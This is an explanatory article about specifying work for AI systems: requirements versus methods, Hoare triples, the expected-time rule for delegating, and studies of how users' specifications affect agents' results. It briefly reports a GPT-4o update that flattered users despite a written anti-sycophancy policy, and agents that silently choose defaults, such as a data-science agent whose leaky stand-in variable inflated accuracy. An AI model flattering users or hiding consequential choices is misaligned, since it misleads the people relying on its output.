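# Specifying Work for AI Systems: Saying What Is Wanted Without Saying How, and Whether the Skill Can Be Taught

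## What it means to specify work rather than prescribe how it is done

Specifying work means stating what must be true of the finished result, including its limits, and leaving open how someone produces it, whereas prescribing work means dictating the steps. Engineers, programmers and government buyers have drawn this distinction for decades. FAR's *37.602 Performance work statement* (2026), part of the US federal purchasing rules, requires agencies to describe work, as far as practicable, by its required results rather than by how the contractor does it or how many hours it takes. Interest in the distinction has grown with generative AI, which produces text, code or images from written instructions, because many practitioners now hold that specifying is the most important skill in using it.

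A *specification* states what must be true of the result. It consists of *requirements*, each a condition that the result must meet. The *implementation* is the particular steps, methods or code that produce the result. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2026), a set of teaching slides on space systems, gives engineering students a checklist for keeping the two apart, including the rule that a requirement should state the problem and not the solution.

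A *prompt* is the text a person gives an AI system to start or steer its work. It can hold a specification, a list of steps, some of both, or neither. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human input along the way. *Delegation* is handing a person or an agent a task, with some freedom to decide how to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, defines it similarly, as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and contrasts agents with older automation, which followed fixed workflows and had little discretion to misuse. Specifying is only part of delegation, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines to include responsibility, accountability and ways of establishing trust, as well as clear specifications and clarity of intent.

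### Sorting a list

Programmers' standard example of a specification is sorting. Someone wants a program that takes a list of numbers and puts it in order. Two conditions capture what she wants:

- The output is in order: no item is larger than the one after it.
- The output is a rearrangement of the input: it has exactly the same items, each occurring as many times as before.

For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the only list that meets both conditions is 1, 1, 2, 3. Both conditions are *invariants*, which means they must hold for every input.

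Neither condition specifies a sorting method. One program might take the numbers one at a time and insert each into its place among those already in order. Another might split the list in half, sort each half, and merge the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of techniques for proving programs correct, gives one specification of this kind for a group of sorting algorithms.

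The rearrangement condition is easy to forget, since in ordinary speech "sorted" just means "in order". *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, a programming tutorial from F# for Fun and Profit, shows what happens without it. The tutorial imagines a developer who does the least that will pass. Given only the order condition, he writes a function that always returns an empty list. It passes all 100 automatic tests, because an empty list has no two neighbours in the wrong order. If the output must also be as long as the input, he repeats the first item, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 1, 1, which is in order and has the right length. The rearrangement condition rules out both functions.

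There is a compact notation for all this, {P} C {Q}. P is the *precondition*, which must hold before the work starts. C is the command, meaning the program. Q is the *postcondition*, which must hold at the end. The whole line means that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. The idea comes from the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), though he put the braces elsewhere and wrote P{Q}R, with Q for the program. Sorting looks like this:

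{a is a list of numbers, and a₀ is a copy of it} sort {a is in order, and a is a rearrangement of a₀}

The copy is necessary because the program overwrites a, and the postcondition has to refer to the original. Someone writing a specification fills in P and Q and leaves C blank. Hoare pointed out that this lets a programmer replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness.

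The guarantee applies only if the program finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and its postcondition is that x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. When y is zero, the subtraction never ends and the program gives no answer, but the triple is still true. Anyone who wants an answer has to require that y is above zero and, separately, that the program stops.

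Hoare himself once left the rearrangement condition out of a postcondition. In 1971 he published a proof of a program called Find, which reorders an array so that nothing to the left of a chosen position is larger than the item there and nothing to the right is smaller. An array full of zeros would satisfy the postcondition he wrote. *Formal Proof of a Program* (Filliâtre, 2001) recounts that Hoare addressed this near the end with a brief informal argument that the program cannot lose items because it only swaps pairs of them. The argument is sound, but it depends on the program's steps, so it would not have stopped a second programmer, working only from the postcondition, from writing a program that loses items. Filliâtre redid the proof with a computer proof assistant and added the missing condition to the postcondition.

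How much a specification leaves open has an exact answer too, at least for outputs. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a programming language in which people write only specifications, while an AI model supplies the code and a proof that it complies. They call a specification unambiguous when any two acceptable outputs for the same input must be equal. Write pre(x) for the precondition on an input x, and q(x, o) for "o is an acceptable output for x". Then, for every x, o₁ and o₂:

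pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂

Sorting whole numbers passes this test, but sorting staff records by surname fails it because two people called Smith can come in either order. That may be fine. But if the requester wanted the longer-serving Smith first, her instruction has a fault called *underspecification*, which means that several results would satisfy it and she wants only some of them.

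Even an unambiguous specification leaves open how to implement it. Henniger and colleagues gave the same three specifications to two AI systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra, and both produced programs that a proof checker accepted. On the hardest Sudoku workload, after a round of optimization, Claude's solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT's took 47.8 seconds. Both solvers met the specification, which had no speed requirement.

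### Booking a trip

Office work offers the same choice. Suppose a manager in Leeds wants her colleague Priya at a client's meeting in London, and asks a booking clerk to arrange it. She could write the request as steps:

1. Search the rail company's website for trains from Leeds to London on Tuesday 9 March.
2. Buy a standard return, going out on the 7:15 and coming back at 17:30 on Wednesday.
3. Book a single room at the Station Hotel for Tuesday night.
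4. Email Priya the confirmations.

Or she could write it as a result with limits:

- Priya is at the client's office by 11:00 on Tuesday 9 March and back in Leeds by 21:00 on Wednesday.
- She has a room for Tuesday night within 20 minutes' walk of the office.
- Travel and room together cost £350 or less.
- The clerk makes no booking that Priya cannot cancel for a full refund.
- Priya has the confirmations by noon on Friday.

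In Hoare's terms, the list is Q. P might be that the clerk has a working company card and that Priya is free on both days. The clerk chooses C. The line about refunds is a *negative requirement*: it states what the result must not do or what must not happen while the work is being done.

If the 7:15 is full, the steps no longer help the clerk. He can go back and ask, or guess whether a later train would do without knowing about the 11:00 meeting. The second version lets him choose another train or a coach and know whether he has succeeded. It takes the manager more thought, because she has to work out the deadline, budget and walking distance, which she could leave unstated or never consider when she wrote the steps. It also still allows bad results that its requirements don't rule out, such as putting Priya on a coach at three in the morning.

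Someone eventually has to decide the details that a specification leaves out. If the manager doesn't choose when the coach leaves, the clerk does. *How Detailed Should Requirements Be?*, a Modern Analyst article for people who write software requirements, includes the maxim "The requirements might be vague, but the product will be specific."

### Telling a requirement from a method

"Use the train" could belong to either version. For Priya, the train is a method, one way to meet her requirement of being in London by 11:00. The booking clerk's job starts after someone has chosen rail, so the same instruction is a requirement for him, and his methods are the website, the telephone and the ticket office.

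An instruction is a "what" or a "how" only in relation to somebody's job. *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering* (Siddiqi, 1994) quotes the software engineer Alan Davis: "one person's 'how' is another person's 'what.'" In a chain of decisions, every middle level is both. *Writing Good Requirements* (Hooks, 1993) describes this chain in spacecraft and other large systems. The system designer receives a statement of what the system must do, decides how, and turns that decision into a statement of what each subsystem must do. The subsystem designer does the same for the components.

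A requester can usually tell whether an instruction specifies the work or prescribes a method for a given reader by asking whether she would accept a different method that met every stated condition. If the manager would be just as happy with a 7:45 train that reaches London in time, "the 7:15" was a method, and she can delete it. If she would refuse a flight that met every limit on her list, either the train is a requirement or the list is missing a condition. For example, the company might have a policy on emissions, or Priya might need three quiet hours to prepare. Asking why she would refuse the flight reveals the missing condition, and once it is written down, the train may turn out to be optional.

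Hooks also recommends asking why, and gives cases from her own field. One specification, for a tool to manage requirements, began by requiring that the tool "provide a data base". Asking why revealed that the real needs were to trace links between requirements, attach attributes to them, and sort them. She warned that the original wording might force a design nobody had meant to insist on. Worse, it might lead its author to think the needs were covered, when a supplier could deliver a database that did none of those things.

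Her other case concerns a planned vehicle to return crews from orbit. An engineer wrote that it should enter only in certain sea conditions, though nothing required it to land in water. He had been working on a water-landing design, and his actual worry was that the crew could not safely stay in the capsule for long. Hooks's corrected requirement was that the crew must be able to get out within a set time of landing, on water or on land.

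A method can remain a requirement after the question is asked if there is a good reason for it. The International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) advises writers to avoid stating implementation "unless there is rationale for constraining the design". The test is also limited because the requester can answer only for alternatives she thinks of, and she may not think of the coach at three in the morning.

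### Prompt wording, length and checking

Specifying work means saying which results the user would accept. Replacing "a cheap hotel" with "a room under £120" changes which results qualify. People often confuse this with skill at prompting, such as knowing phrases that are supposed to improve the output. Telling an AI system that it is a world-class expert or promising it a tip may affect the output, but it doesn't change what the user would accept. Clear wording matters because it shows which results are acceptable. Hooks warns against "rapid" and "user-friendly" because people interpret them differently, and against "minimize" because nobody can tell when they have finished minimizing. But she would also remove a clearly worded requirement if nobody needed it.

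Specifying work also doesn't mean writing a great deal. The steps for Priya's trip could run to three pages, with a screenshot for every click, and still leave out the meeting at 11:00. Hooks observes that people who have to write requirements put down everything they can think of. One specification for a space station training simulator required a highly accurate star field because another simulator was getting one, although the crew would not navigate by the stars and needed only something to look at for orientation. But a good specification can still be long. In the experiment by Henniger and colleagues, the specification of a file compressor took 81 lines, and GPT's first program to meet it took 72, not counting the proof. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, a complete formal specification for a messy real application is often longer and harder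 to write than the program itself.

Of the three abilities, checking the result is the closest to specifying, because a checker needs a standard and the specification supplies it. Hooks tells authors to decide how they will verify each requirement as they write it. This yields an *acceptance criterion*, a test agreed beforehand for judging whether the result is finished. Still, the two abilities are distinct. A clerk can check work against a list of conditions that he could not have written. A person can also specify something she has no easy way to check. F# for Fun and Profit notes that it is simple to confirm that a path leads out of a maze, but much harder to confirm that it is the shortest one.

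Tests can also give false confidence in the specification behind them. The sample sorting test in *The Specification Spectrum* runs a program on many random lists and checks only that each item is no larger than the next. A program that always returned an empty list would pass. INCOSE distinguishes between whether the builders built the thing right and whether they built the right thing. Testing more random lists would help with the first question, but for the second, someone has to notice that the numbers are missing from the output.

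## The argument that specifying is the skill that matters most

People who rank specifying above every other skill in working with AI usually reason like this:

1. AI makes implementation cheap. A model can write the code, the report or the slides in minutes.
2. The result depends on what the person asked for.
3. Knowing what to ask for is still scarce.
4. Therefore specifying is the decisive skill.

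The premises support a weaker conclusion, that specifying is worth more than it used to be. It matters most only if it matters more than everything else that is still scarce, which might include knowledge of the subject, skill at checking the output, and a sense of which tasks an AI system can do.

### Grove, Mollick and Shihipar

In *The New Code*, a talk to a conference of AI engineers, Sean Grove (2025), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that specifying is the skill that matters most for programmers. He estimated that code is 10 to 20 percent of the value a programmer brings, and that the rest is "structured communication": talking to users, distilling what they need, planning how to meet the need, sharing the plan, and testing whether the program solved the problem. He expects people to notice communication as a bottleneck more as models improve, and he called writing specifications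 that capture a team's full intent "the new scarce skill". He compared keeping the AI's code and throwing away the prompt to shredding source code and carefully saving the binary compiled from it.

Grove gave no data for his percentages. Even if they are right, they don't measure how much of the value comes from specifying, because structured communication as he describes it also includes planning the method and testing the result.

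His main example raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, already had a section against sycophancy when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users absurdly. Grove argues that the document let everyone see that the flattery was a bug, not a policy. But OpenAI had written down what it wanted and still released a model that did something else. It isn't obvious that a clearer specification would have prevented this, though a better check before release might have.

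Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made the case for managers in *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He had given a class four days to create a startup from scratch. Most were executive MBA students who worked as doctors, managers or company leaders, and few had ever coded. They built prototypes with the coding agents Claude Code and Google Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research, pitches and financial models. Mollick estimates that they got about ten times as far toward a real startup as his earlier students had in a semester without AI. Most of the prototypes had a core feature that worked.

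He credits the years they had spent learning to scope problems in their own fields, define deliverables, and notice when a financial model or a medical report was wrong. He writes that AI has made talent "abundant and cheap", and that "What's scarce is knowing what to ask for."

The class had no control group. Mollick compares it with earlier classes that had no AI, which is some evidence about the tools but little about the students' management skills. To test whether those skills mattered, he would need a second group with the same tools and the same four days but no management experience. A class of 19-year-olds might have done just as well. Noticing that a medical report seems wrong takes checking and medical knowledge, not specifying.

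The essay also describes a case in which the request hardly mattered. Mollick asked Claude Code in a few sentences for an original 1980s-style adventure game, and it produced the whole game, including the art. He explains that he didn't need anything specific, so almost any good game would have satisfied him. Results depend on the request when people want something in particular, which he says is normal at work.

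Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, made a narrower claim in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026). He wrote that Fable was the first model with which the quality of the work was "bottlenecked by my ability to clarify its unknowns", meaning the gaps between what he has told the model and what the job involves. Presumably, the limit before then was the model. His account places the change about a year after Grove's talk and covers only one skilled programmer. Shihipar also says that the best users he has watched know both their code and the model's behavior very well, so he isn't describing people who can only specify.

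He often asks Claude to interview him about anything ambiguous, one question at a time. This is a problem for the premise about scarcity, because if a model can work out which questions need an answer, the user no longer has to think of them all. But she still has to know the answers, and on matters of preference nobody else can supply them.

All three men have some stake in the conclusion. Grove and Shihipar worked for companies that sell the models, and Mollick teaches management.

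### When delegation saves time

Mollick also gives a rule for deciding when to hand a task to AI. He states it in words, but it is easy to write as algebra. Let

- T be the time the person would take to do the task herself,
- p be the probability that the AI's output is good enough, and
- A be the time she spends writing the request, waiting, and checking the output.

Suppose she tries the AI once and does the task herself if the output is bad. She spends A either way, and she spends T as well with probability 1 − p. Her expected time is

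A + (1 − p)T

Without the AI she would spend T, so the expected saving is

T − [A + (1 − p)T] = pT − A

Delegation pays when pT is larger than A, or in other words when p > A/T.

Mollick advises delegating a task that takes an hour to do and half an hour to check only if the chance of success is very high. With five minutes for the request and the wait, A is 35 minutes and the threshold is 35/60, or about 58%, so the rule is a bit more permissive than his advice. But even at a 90% chance of success, delegating saves only 19 minutes on average. On a ten-hour task with three hours of overhead, the threshold falls to 30%.

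His main case uses GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task ends in something a professional would deliver, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the scoring: an expert in the field sees the model's work and a human professional's work without knowing which is which, and the model wins, ties or loses. Mollick reports that the tasks took professionals seven hours on average and that checking the AI's work took an hour. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, won or tied 72% of the time, averaged over its Thinking and Pro versions. If checking is the only overhead, then

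pT − A = 0.72 × 7 − 1 = 4.04 hours

Mollick estimates a saving of three hours. He mentions the time it takes to write the prompt but doesn't put a number on it. If writing the prompt and waiting take another hour, A is two hours and the saving is 3.04 hours, which matches his estimate. An hour would be plausible for describing a day's work, and it would make specifying about half of the overhead.

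The success rate has changed a lot in a short time. In the first round of results in 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the figure for the new model was 84.9%, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) puts the release on 23 April 2026. With T at seven hours, the rule gives these savings:

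| Model | Wins or ties | Saving if A is 1 hour | Saving if A is 2 hours | Most that a higher p could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% | 2.3 hours | 1.3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 72% | 4.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 4.9 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.1 hours |

Newer models generally score higher on the same tasks, but the scores compare them with other models, not with people. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. That is 266 points above the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which on a standard Elo scale means winning about 82% of comparisons with it. This 82% can't serve as p, because the opponent is another model. New releases also don't always score higher. In September, Artificial Analysis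 (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test.

The last column of the table counts against the argument. A better specification helps by raising p, but each extra hour spent writing it adds an hour to A. On a seven-hour task, an extra hour of writing saves time overall only if it raises p by more than 1/7, or about 14 percentage points. The most p could rise was 28 points with GPT-5.2, and it is 15 with GPT-5.5, so even a perfect specification could now save only about an hour more than an ordinary one, before counting the time to write it. For tasks of a fixed length, better models therefore make better specifying less valuable, which is the opposite of what Grove predicted. His prediction can still come true if people respond to better models by handing over longer jobs, since the same 15 points would save six hours on a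 40-hour job.

Another reason not to read too much into the 72% is that GDPval gives models detailed instructions. One task asks for a stage plot for a touring band, and the prompt explains who uses in-ear monitors, where the drummer's speaker goes, which instruments need a special connection box, and that the plot must be one landscape page with the front of the stage at the bottom. Because someone has already specified the work, GDPval mostly measures implementation, and a person with a vague request should expect a lower p. When a model loses on a task like this one, vague instructions are probably not the main reason. A win or a tie also doesn't guarantee that the work meets a particular user's standard, which is what p measures in Mollick's rule.

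Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. At 35%, delegating a six-hour task with two hours of overhead saves six minutes on average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Someone who delegates the monitoring and writes the serving code herself benefits from judging tasks well, regardless of how she words her requests.

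It isn't clear that people make this judgment. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports an experiment with 73 people who edited a website's content. Some could choose between doing each operation themselves and asking an AI assistant. The type of operation had no significant relation to whether they delegated, even though deleting something is riskier than looking it up. Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant. The tasks were simple, so there may have been little to gain from choosing carefully. Still, these users mostly followed their own habits rather than a rule like p > A/T, which depends on the task.

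The rule also counts only the person's time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. One attempt may be cheap compared with a professional's wages, but thousands of attempts are not, and many agents working from a bad request can waste a lot of money. This makes specifying more valuable, but it also weakens the claim that implementation is nearly free.

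### Expertise and faster checking

Mollick suggests making delegation more worthwhile by giving better instructions, giving better feedback so that the AI needs fewer attempts, and finding quicker ways to evaluate the output. Only the first is clearly a matter of specifying. In his seven-hour case, cutting evaluation from an hour to 30 minutes saves half an hour every time. A better specification that took no longer to write would have to raise p, the AI's chance of success, by 7 points to save as much.

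He then says that subject expertise improves all of these, because an expert knows what instructions to give, notices problems more easily, and corrects them better. If so, his argument supports expertise at least as strongly as specifying. Expertise raises p and lowers A, whereas a fuller specification usually raises both.

Expertise improves results partly through specifying, because an expert knows what to ask for. But if that ability comes mostly from knowing the field, "learn to specify" amounts to "learn your subject", and is less general advice than it sounds. A general course on writing specifications would then do little for someone who doesn't know the subject.

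Experts are also faster at doing the work themselves, which Mollick doesn't discuss. If an expert needs four hours for a task that takes others seven, she has less time to save. With p at 72% and A at two hours, she saves about 53 minutes, while the others save about three hours. She could easily be better at using AI than a novice and still gain less from it.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 5,172 human agents in a large customer-support operation who received an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained 30%, while the most skilled gained little speed and their quality declined slightly. The assistant had learned from the conversations of top performers, so it gave novices something the best agents already had. It supported agents during live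 chats and did not carry out whole tasks from a specification.

### How far users' skill changes the results

The most direct evidence comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*. They recruited 93 workers in the United States through a freelancing site, gave them realistic tasks from their own occupations, and assigned each of them at random to one of five AI agents for each task. This produced 386 sessions. An automated grader scored each result from 0 to 100, and the researchers modeled the score as

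score = agent's skill + worker's skill + noise

Each worker used several agents, and each agent worked with many people, so the model can separate the two kinds of skill. The researchers then compared these sessions with the same agents working alone. Workers in the top quarter for skill beat the lone agent 74% of the time, compared with 27% for workers in the bottom quarter.

That large gap suggests that an unskilled user can be worse than no user. But as Riva and colleagues point out, the skill estimates come from the same outcomes used in the comparison. Each worker had only about four sessions, so even if all 93 had been equally skilled, some would have had good sessions by luck and landed in the top quarter. Ranking workers on some of their sessions and comparing them on the others would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

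On average, however, sessions with a human scored 78.6. The three agents that the researchers ran alone, with a prompt written by AI researchers, averaged between 77.2 and 79.4. The human sessions included two other agents, so the comparison is rough, but the typical worker doesn't seem to have added much.

Shao and colleagues also had an AI model read the logs and record whether each worker showed any of 11 behaviors. Six went with significantly higher scores. In five of them, the worker said something about the desired result:

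- who the output was for (84.7 on average, against 68.1 without this)
- the tone and style (83.9 against 73.2)
- examples of what good output looks like (82.8 against 73.5)
- the goal, before asking for help (79.8 against 69.6)
- the format and structure (79.6 against 71.1)

The sixth was telling the agent how to behave, for example by asking it to act as a critic. Checking facts, challenging weak reasoning and refining the output were among the behaviors with no significant relation to the score, and the number of messages made no difference. This is probably the best evidence that specifying matters more than checking, at least for getting a high score.

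The argument has weaknesses. Clarifying the goal had a correlation of only 0.141 with the score, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. Workers who clarified their goals may also have been more careful in other ways that raised their scores. And clarifying the goal was not scarce, since the averages imply that workers did it in about 88% of sessions.

Above all, every worker started with a written task and could pass on the goal, the format and perhaps the audience just by pasting it into the agent's window. So the scores reflect how well people passed on a specification and added to it. Mollick and Grove consider a different ability scarce, which is working out what a client or a boss wants when nobody has written it down, and the scores don't measure that.

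An agent can also take over some of the work of organizing a task. *Human Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI ran the workflow, broke the task into parts, and called on the person when it needed a judgment. Accuracy on a planning task was 86.7, against 72.7 in the comparison condition, and scores for a story-writing task rose from 58.6 to 68.4. Breaking a task into parts is mostly implementation, so these results fit the idea that people should supply the "what" and leave the "how" to the machine. But a well-designed agent can also ask for decisions as they come up, in which case the user needs good judgment more than the ability to write everything down beforehand.

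Judgment in turn depends on knowing the subject, and Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) show how in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes with the same AI agent on a data-science task from a real hiring process. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving, such as a pattern of low activity.

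When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make its predictions. The model scored above 90% accuracy because it was predicting a value calculated from its own inputs, so the score didn't show whether it could predict who would leave.

Nine participants pasted the instructions in and asked for a plan. Their work averaged 82% on completeness and 51% on validity (how sound the analysis was). The five who first explored the data and split up the problem averaged 18% on completeness and 65% on validity. Overall, novices finished more, but the eight experts scored somewhat higher on validity (59% against 50%) and much higher on understanding what they had made (51% against 22%). These results are only suggestive because the study had few participants and a short time limit, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses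 for larger studies.

A specification would have caught the flaw if it had forbidden the stand-in from using any variable that the model uses to make predictions. But a person has to know about this mistake to think of forbidding it, and knowing about it in general wasn't enough. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had the flaw and didn't notice it, including four experts. The only two participants who spotted or deliberately avoided it were data scientists.

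## How an AI system fills the gaps in a specification

The instructions in Ma and colleagues' experiment didn't define what counted as leaving the company, so the agent made up a definition and built its analysis on it. AI systems often handle underspecification this way:

1. An instruction leaves a choice open.
2. The model picks a plausible default without asking.
3. The choice becomes part of the result, and later work builds on it.
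4. The user sees a finished result, with nothing in it to show that there was a choice.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives an imagined example. Nikos is building a conference website, and he asks a coding agent to restrict who can see what on the page for each submitted paper. The agent produces a long plan, and one line of it says to hide reviewers' names from authors, which makes the review single-blind. Nikos would have preferred double-blind review, which also hides authors' names from reviewers, but the plan doesn't include that option, and accepting the plan is easiest. The finished page works, so he may not notice the difference until a reviewer mentions an author by name.

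If Nikos had written the program himself, he would have been more likely to notice the choice. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers work out a specification in their heads as they write code. Nikos would have thought about authors' names when he wrote the line that displays them.

### Where the default comes from

A model's guess depends on everything in its input, and the user's words may be a tiny part of that. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the text that coding agents send to their models, describes a Claude Code request in which the one sentence the user typed made up 0.03% of the total. The rest included the agent's built-in instructions, descriptions of its tools, and facts such as the date. Users generally can't see this text in the interface, and it can change from one release to the next.

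Existing work also strongly influences how an AI system fills gaps. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four coding agents small jobs that each had two equally correct solutions, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. When the project contained no similar code, all four agents preferred the same solution in each of six pairs. When all the similar code used the other solution, they switched to it in 359 of 360 trials.

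The researchers had told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the switch itself isn't surprising, but how much it depended on which files contained the examples is. Three examples in files about the same kind of record produced the switch 96% of the time, compared with 4% for three examples in files about a neighbouring kind. In some settings, moving an example from one file to another changed the rate from 0% to 100%. A user who tells an agent to "do it the way we usually do" may not be able to predict which convention it will follow.

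Stating the choice works much better. In one test, all the existing code conflicted with the solution the researchers wanted. Without guidance, the agents produced working code with that solution in none of 60 trials. They did so in 38 when the request included a code example of the solution, and in 59 when the request stated it as a rule that took precedence over existing code.

Shared defaults can also hide a gap from a user who compares two agents' results on the same job. If both agents fill the gap in the same way, their results will agree, and the user may conclude that the specification left nothing to decide.

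### An experiment with three levels of specification

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often such gaps lead to failures, and how many of the failures people can prevent by specifying more. They recruited 72 people who had taken courses in requirements, and had each of them write a Python program with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. The participants worked under one of three conditions, with 24 people in each:

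- **No template.** They prompted the model however they liked.
- **Light template.** Before coding, they wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- **Full template.** They wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, and also functional requirements (what the program must do), invariants, negative requirements, edge cases (unusual inputs) and tie-breaking rules (which valid result takes priority).

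Half of each group wrote a function that takes the day's events and the length of a new meeting and returns a list of possible start times. According to the description, a slot should respect "typical working hours" and not conflict with existing events, and the list should be empty if nothing fits. The other half wrote a function that decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The researchers ran each program on 33 tests that the participants never saw.

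Programs failed an average of 21.54 tests with no template, 19.67 with the light template (about 9% fewer) and 11.38 with the full template (47% fewer).

Each test belonged to one of five classes. For each class, the table shows the share of tests that programs failed across both tasks, and an example of the kind of gap involved, written as a question about the meeting function.

| Class of failure | A question the meeting task leaves open | No template | Light template | Full template |
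|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken invariant | Must suggestions avoid every event, even if the events arrive out of order? | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Omitted constraint | Must the meeting also end within working hours? | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Unsupported assumption | Can a meeting start at 10:10, or only on the hour and half hour? | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge case | What if an event began before the working day? | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
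| Tie-breaking | In what order should the times appear? | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a program looks for free time between each event and the next one on the list. It works when the events are in order, but if the list gives a 14:00 event before a 10:00 one, the program can suggest a time that is already taken. Another program might check only that a meeting starts during office hours, and offer 16:30 for an hour-long meeting in an office that closes at 17:00. Both programs would probably look fine on the first example a user tried.

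The light template helped little with most of these gaps, presumably because people can fill in "constraints" and "assumptions" with whatever they have already thought of. With a heading such as "invariants", they have to work out what must be true of every list the function could return, and the answer would expose the first program's mistake.

Onagh and Nayebi based the tests on the task descriptions and on plausible rules for each subject, so a program could fail because its author had made a different reasonable choice. For example, a program that ended the day at 18:00 would fail a test that expected 17:00, although "typical working hours" allows both. This may help explain why only one of the 72 programs passed every test; it came from the full-template group. The participants were guessing at somebody else's requirements, and the full template helped them guess better. A manager who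 wants a scheduling tool for her own office already knows when it closes, but may forget to mention it.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. A plain comparison of the three groups shows a very clear difference (p < 0.001). Onagh and Nayebi then fitted a second model that adjusts for the task. In that model, expected failures with the full template were 0.48 times the number without one (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93, p = 0.029). After correction for multiple comparisons, p rose to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The full template probably helped, but "nearly halved" is a rough estimate.

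The experiment can't show which headings did the work. Among people who used a template, those who listed functional requirements had 2.80 times the odds of passing a test, and those who listed invariants or negative requirements had 2.62 times the odds. Acceptance criteria went with lower odds, at 0.37 times. But only the full template asked for the first three, and only the light template asked for acceptance criteria. The average failures give the odds of passing a test under each template, and dividing one by the other gives

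(21.62 / 11.38) ÷ (13.33 / 19.67) = 2.80

This is the same figure as for functional requirements. That figure and the poor result for acceptance criteria most likely both reflect the overall difference between the two templates.

Some of the benefit may have come from thinking rather than from the written text. Prompts from people with the full template included only 60% of what they had specified, compared with 45% for the light template. Onagh and Nayebi therefore describe the benefit as an effect of doing specification work, including the planning and reflection involved.

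### Confidence, and a change of requirements

Participants also predicted how well their programs would do on the hidden tests. Without a template they overestimated the pass rate by 22.8 percentage points, and with the full template they underestimated it by 22.2 points. Onagh and Nayebi call this an improvement in calibration, but predictions with the full template were about as far off as those without one. Predictions were closest with the light template, where participants overestimated the pass rate by 5.7 points. The direction of the error still matters, because someone who overestimates her program might use it with bugs she hasn't looked for, while someone who underestimates it wastes time on extra checks.

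The participants then received a new requirement, which for the meeting function was that no meeting may start after 15:00 on a Friday. The original description doesn't include the day of the week as an input, so even this short rule could require changes throughout the program.

Only eight of the 72 programs lost behaviour that had worked before: two in the group without a template, two with the light template and four with the full one. The averages imply that the affected programs lost about one test each without a template, four or five with the light template, and one with the full template. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications made regressions more common but shallower. This is true compared with the light template, but regressions were just as shallow without a template. With only two affected programs in a group, one bad revision could account for the whole difference.

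### Which unstated requirements models meet anyway

An AI system can meet a requirement that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, and measured how often three models met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

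Models did best on format, at 70.7%. For example, they would put a summary at the start without being told to. The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition. A travel adviser should mention visas for trips abroad and warn about likely bad weather, but users don't typically bring up either in a request. Onagh and Nayebi's participants had similar trouble with rules that matter only for some inputs.

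People don't seem to know which requirements they can safely omit. Without being told to, models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from prompts already in use, so those lines of the prompts were mostly redundant.

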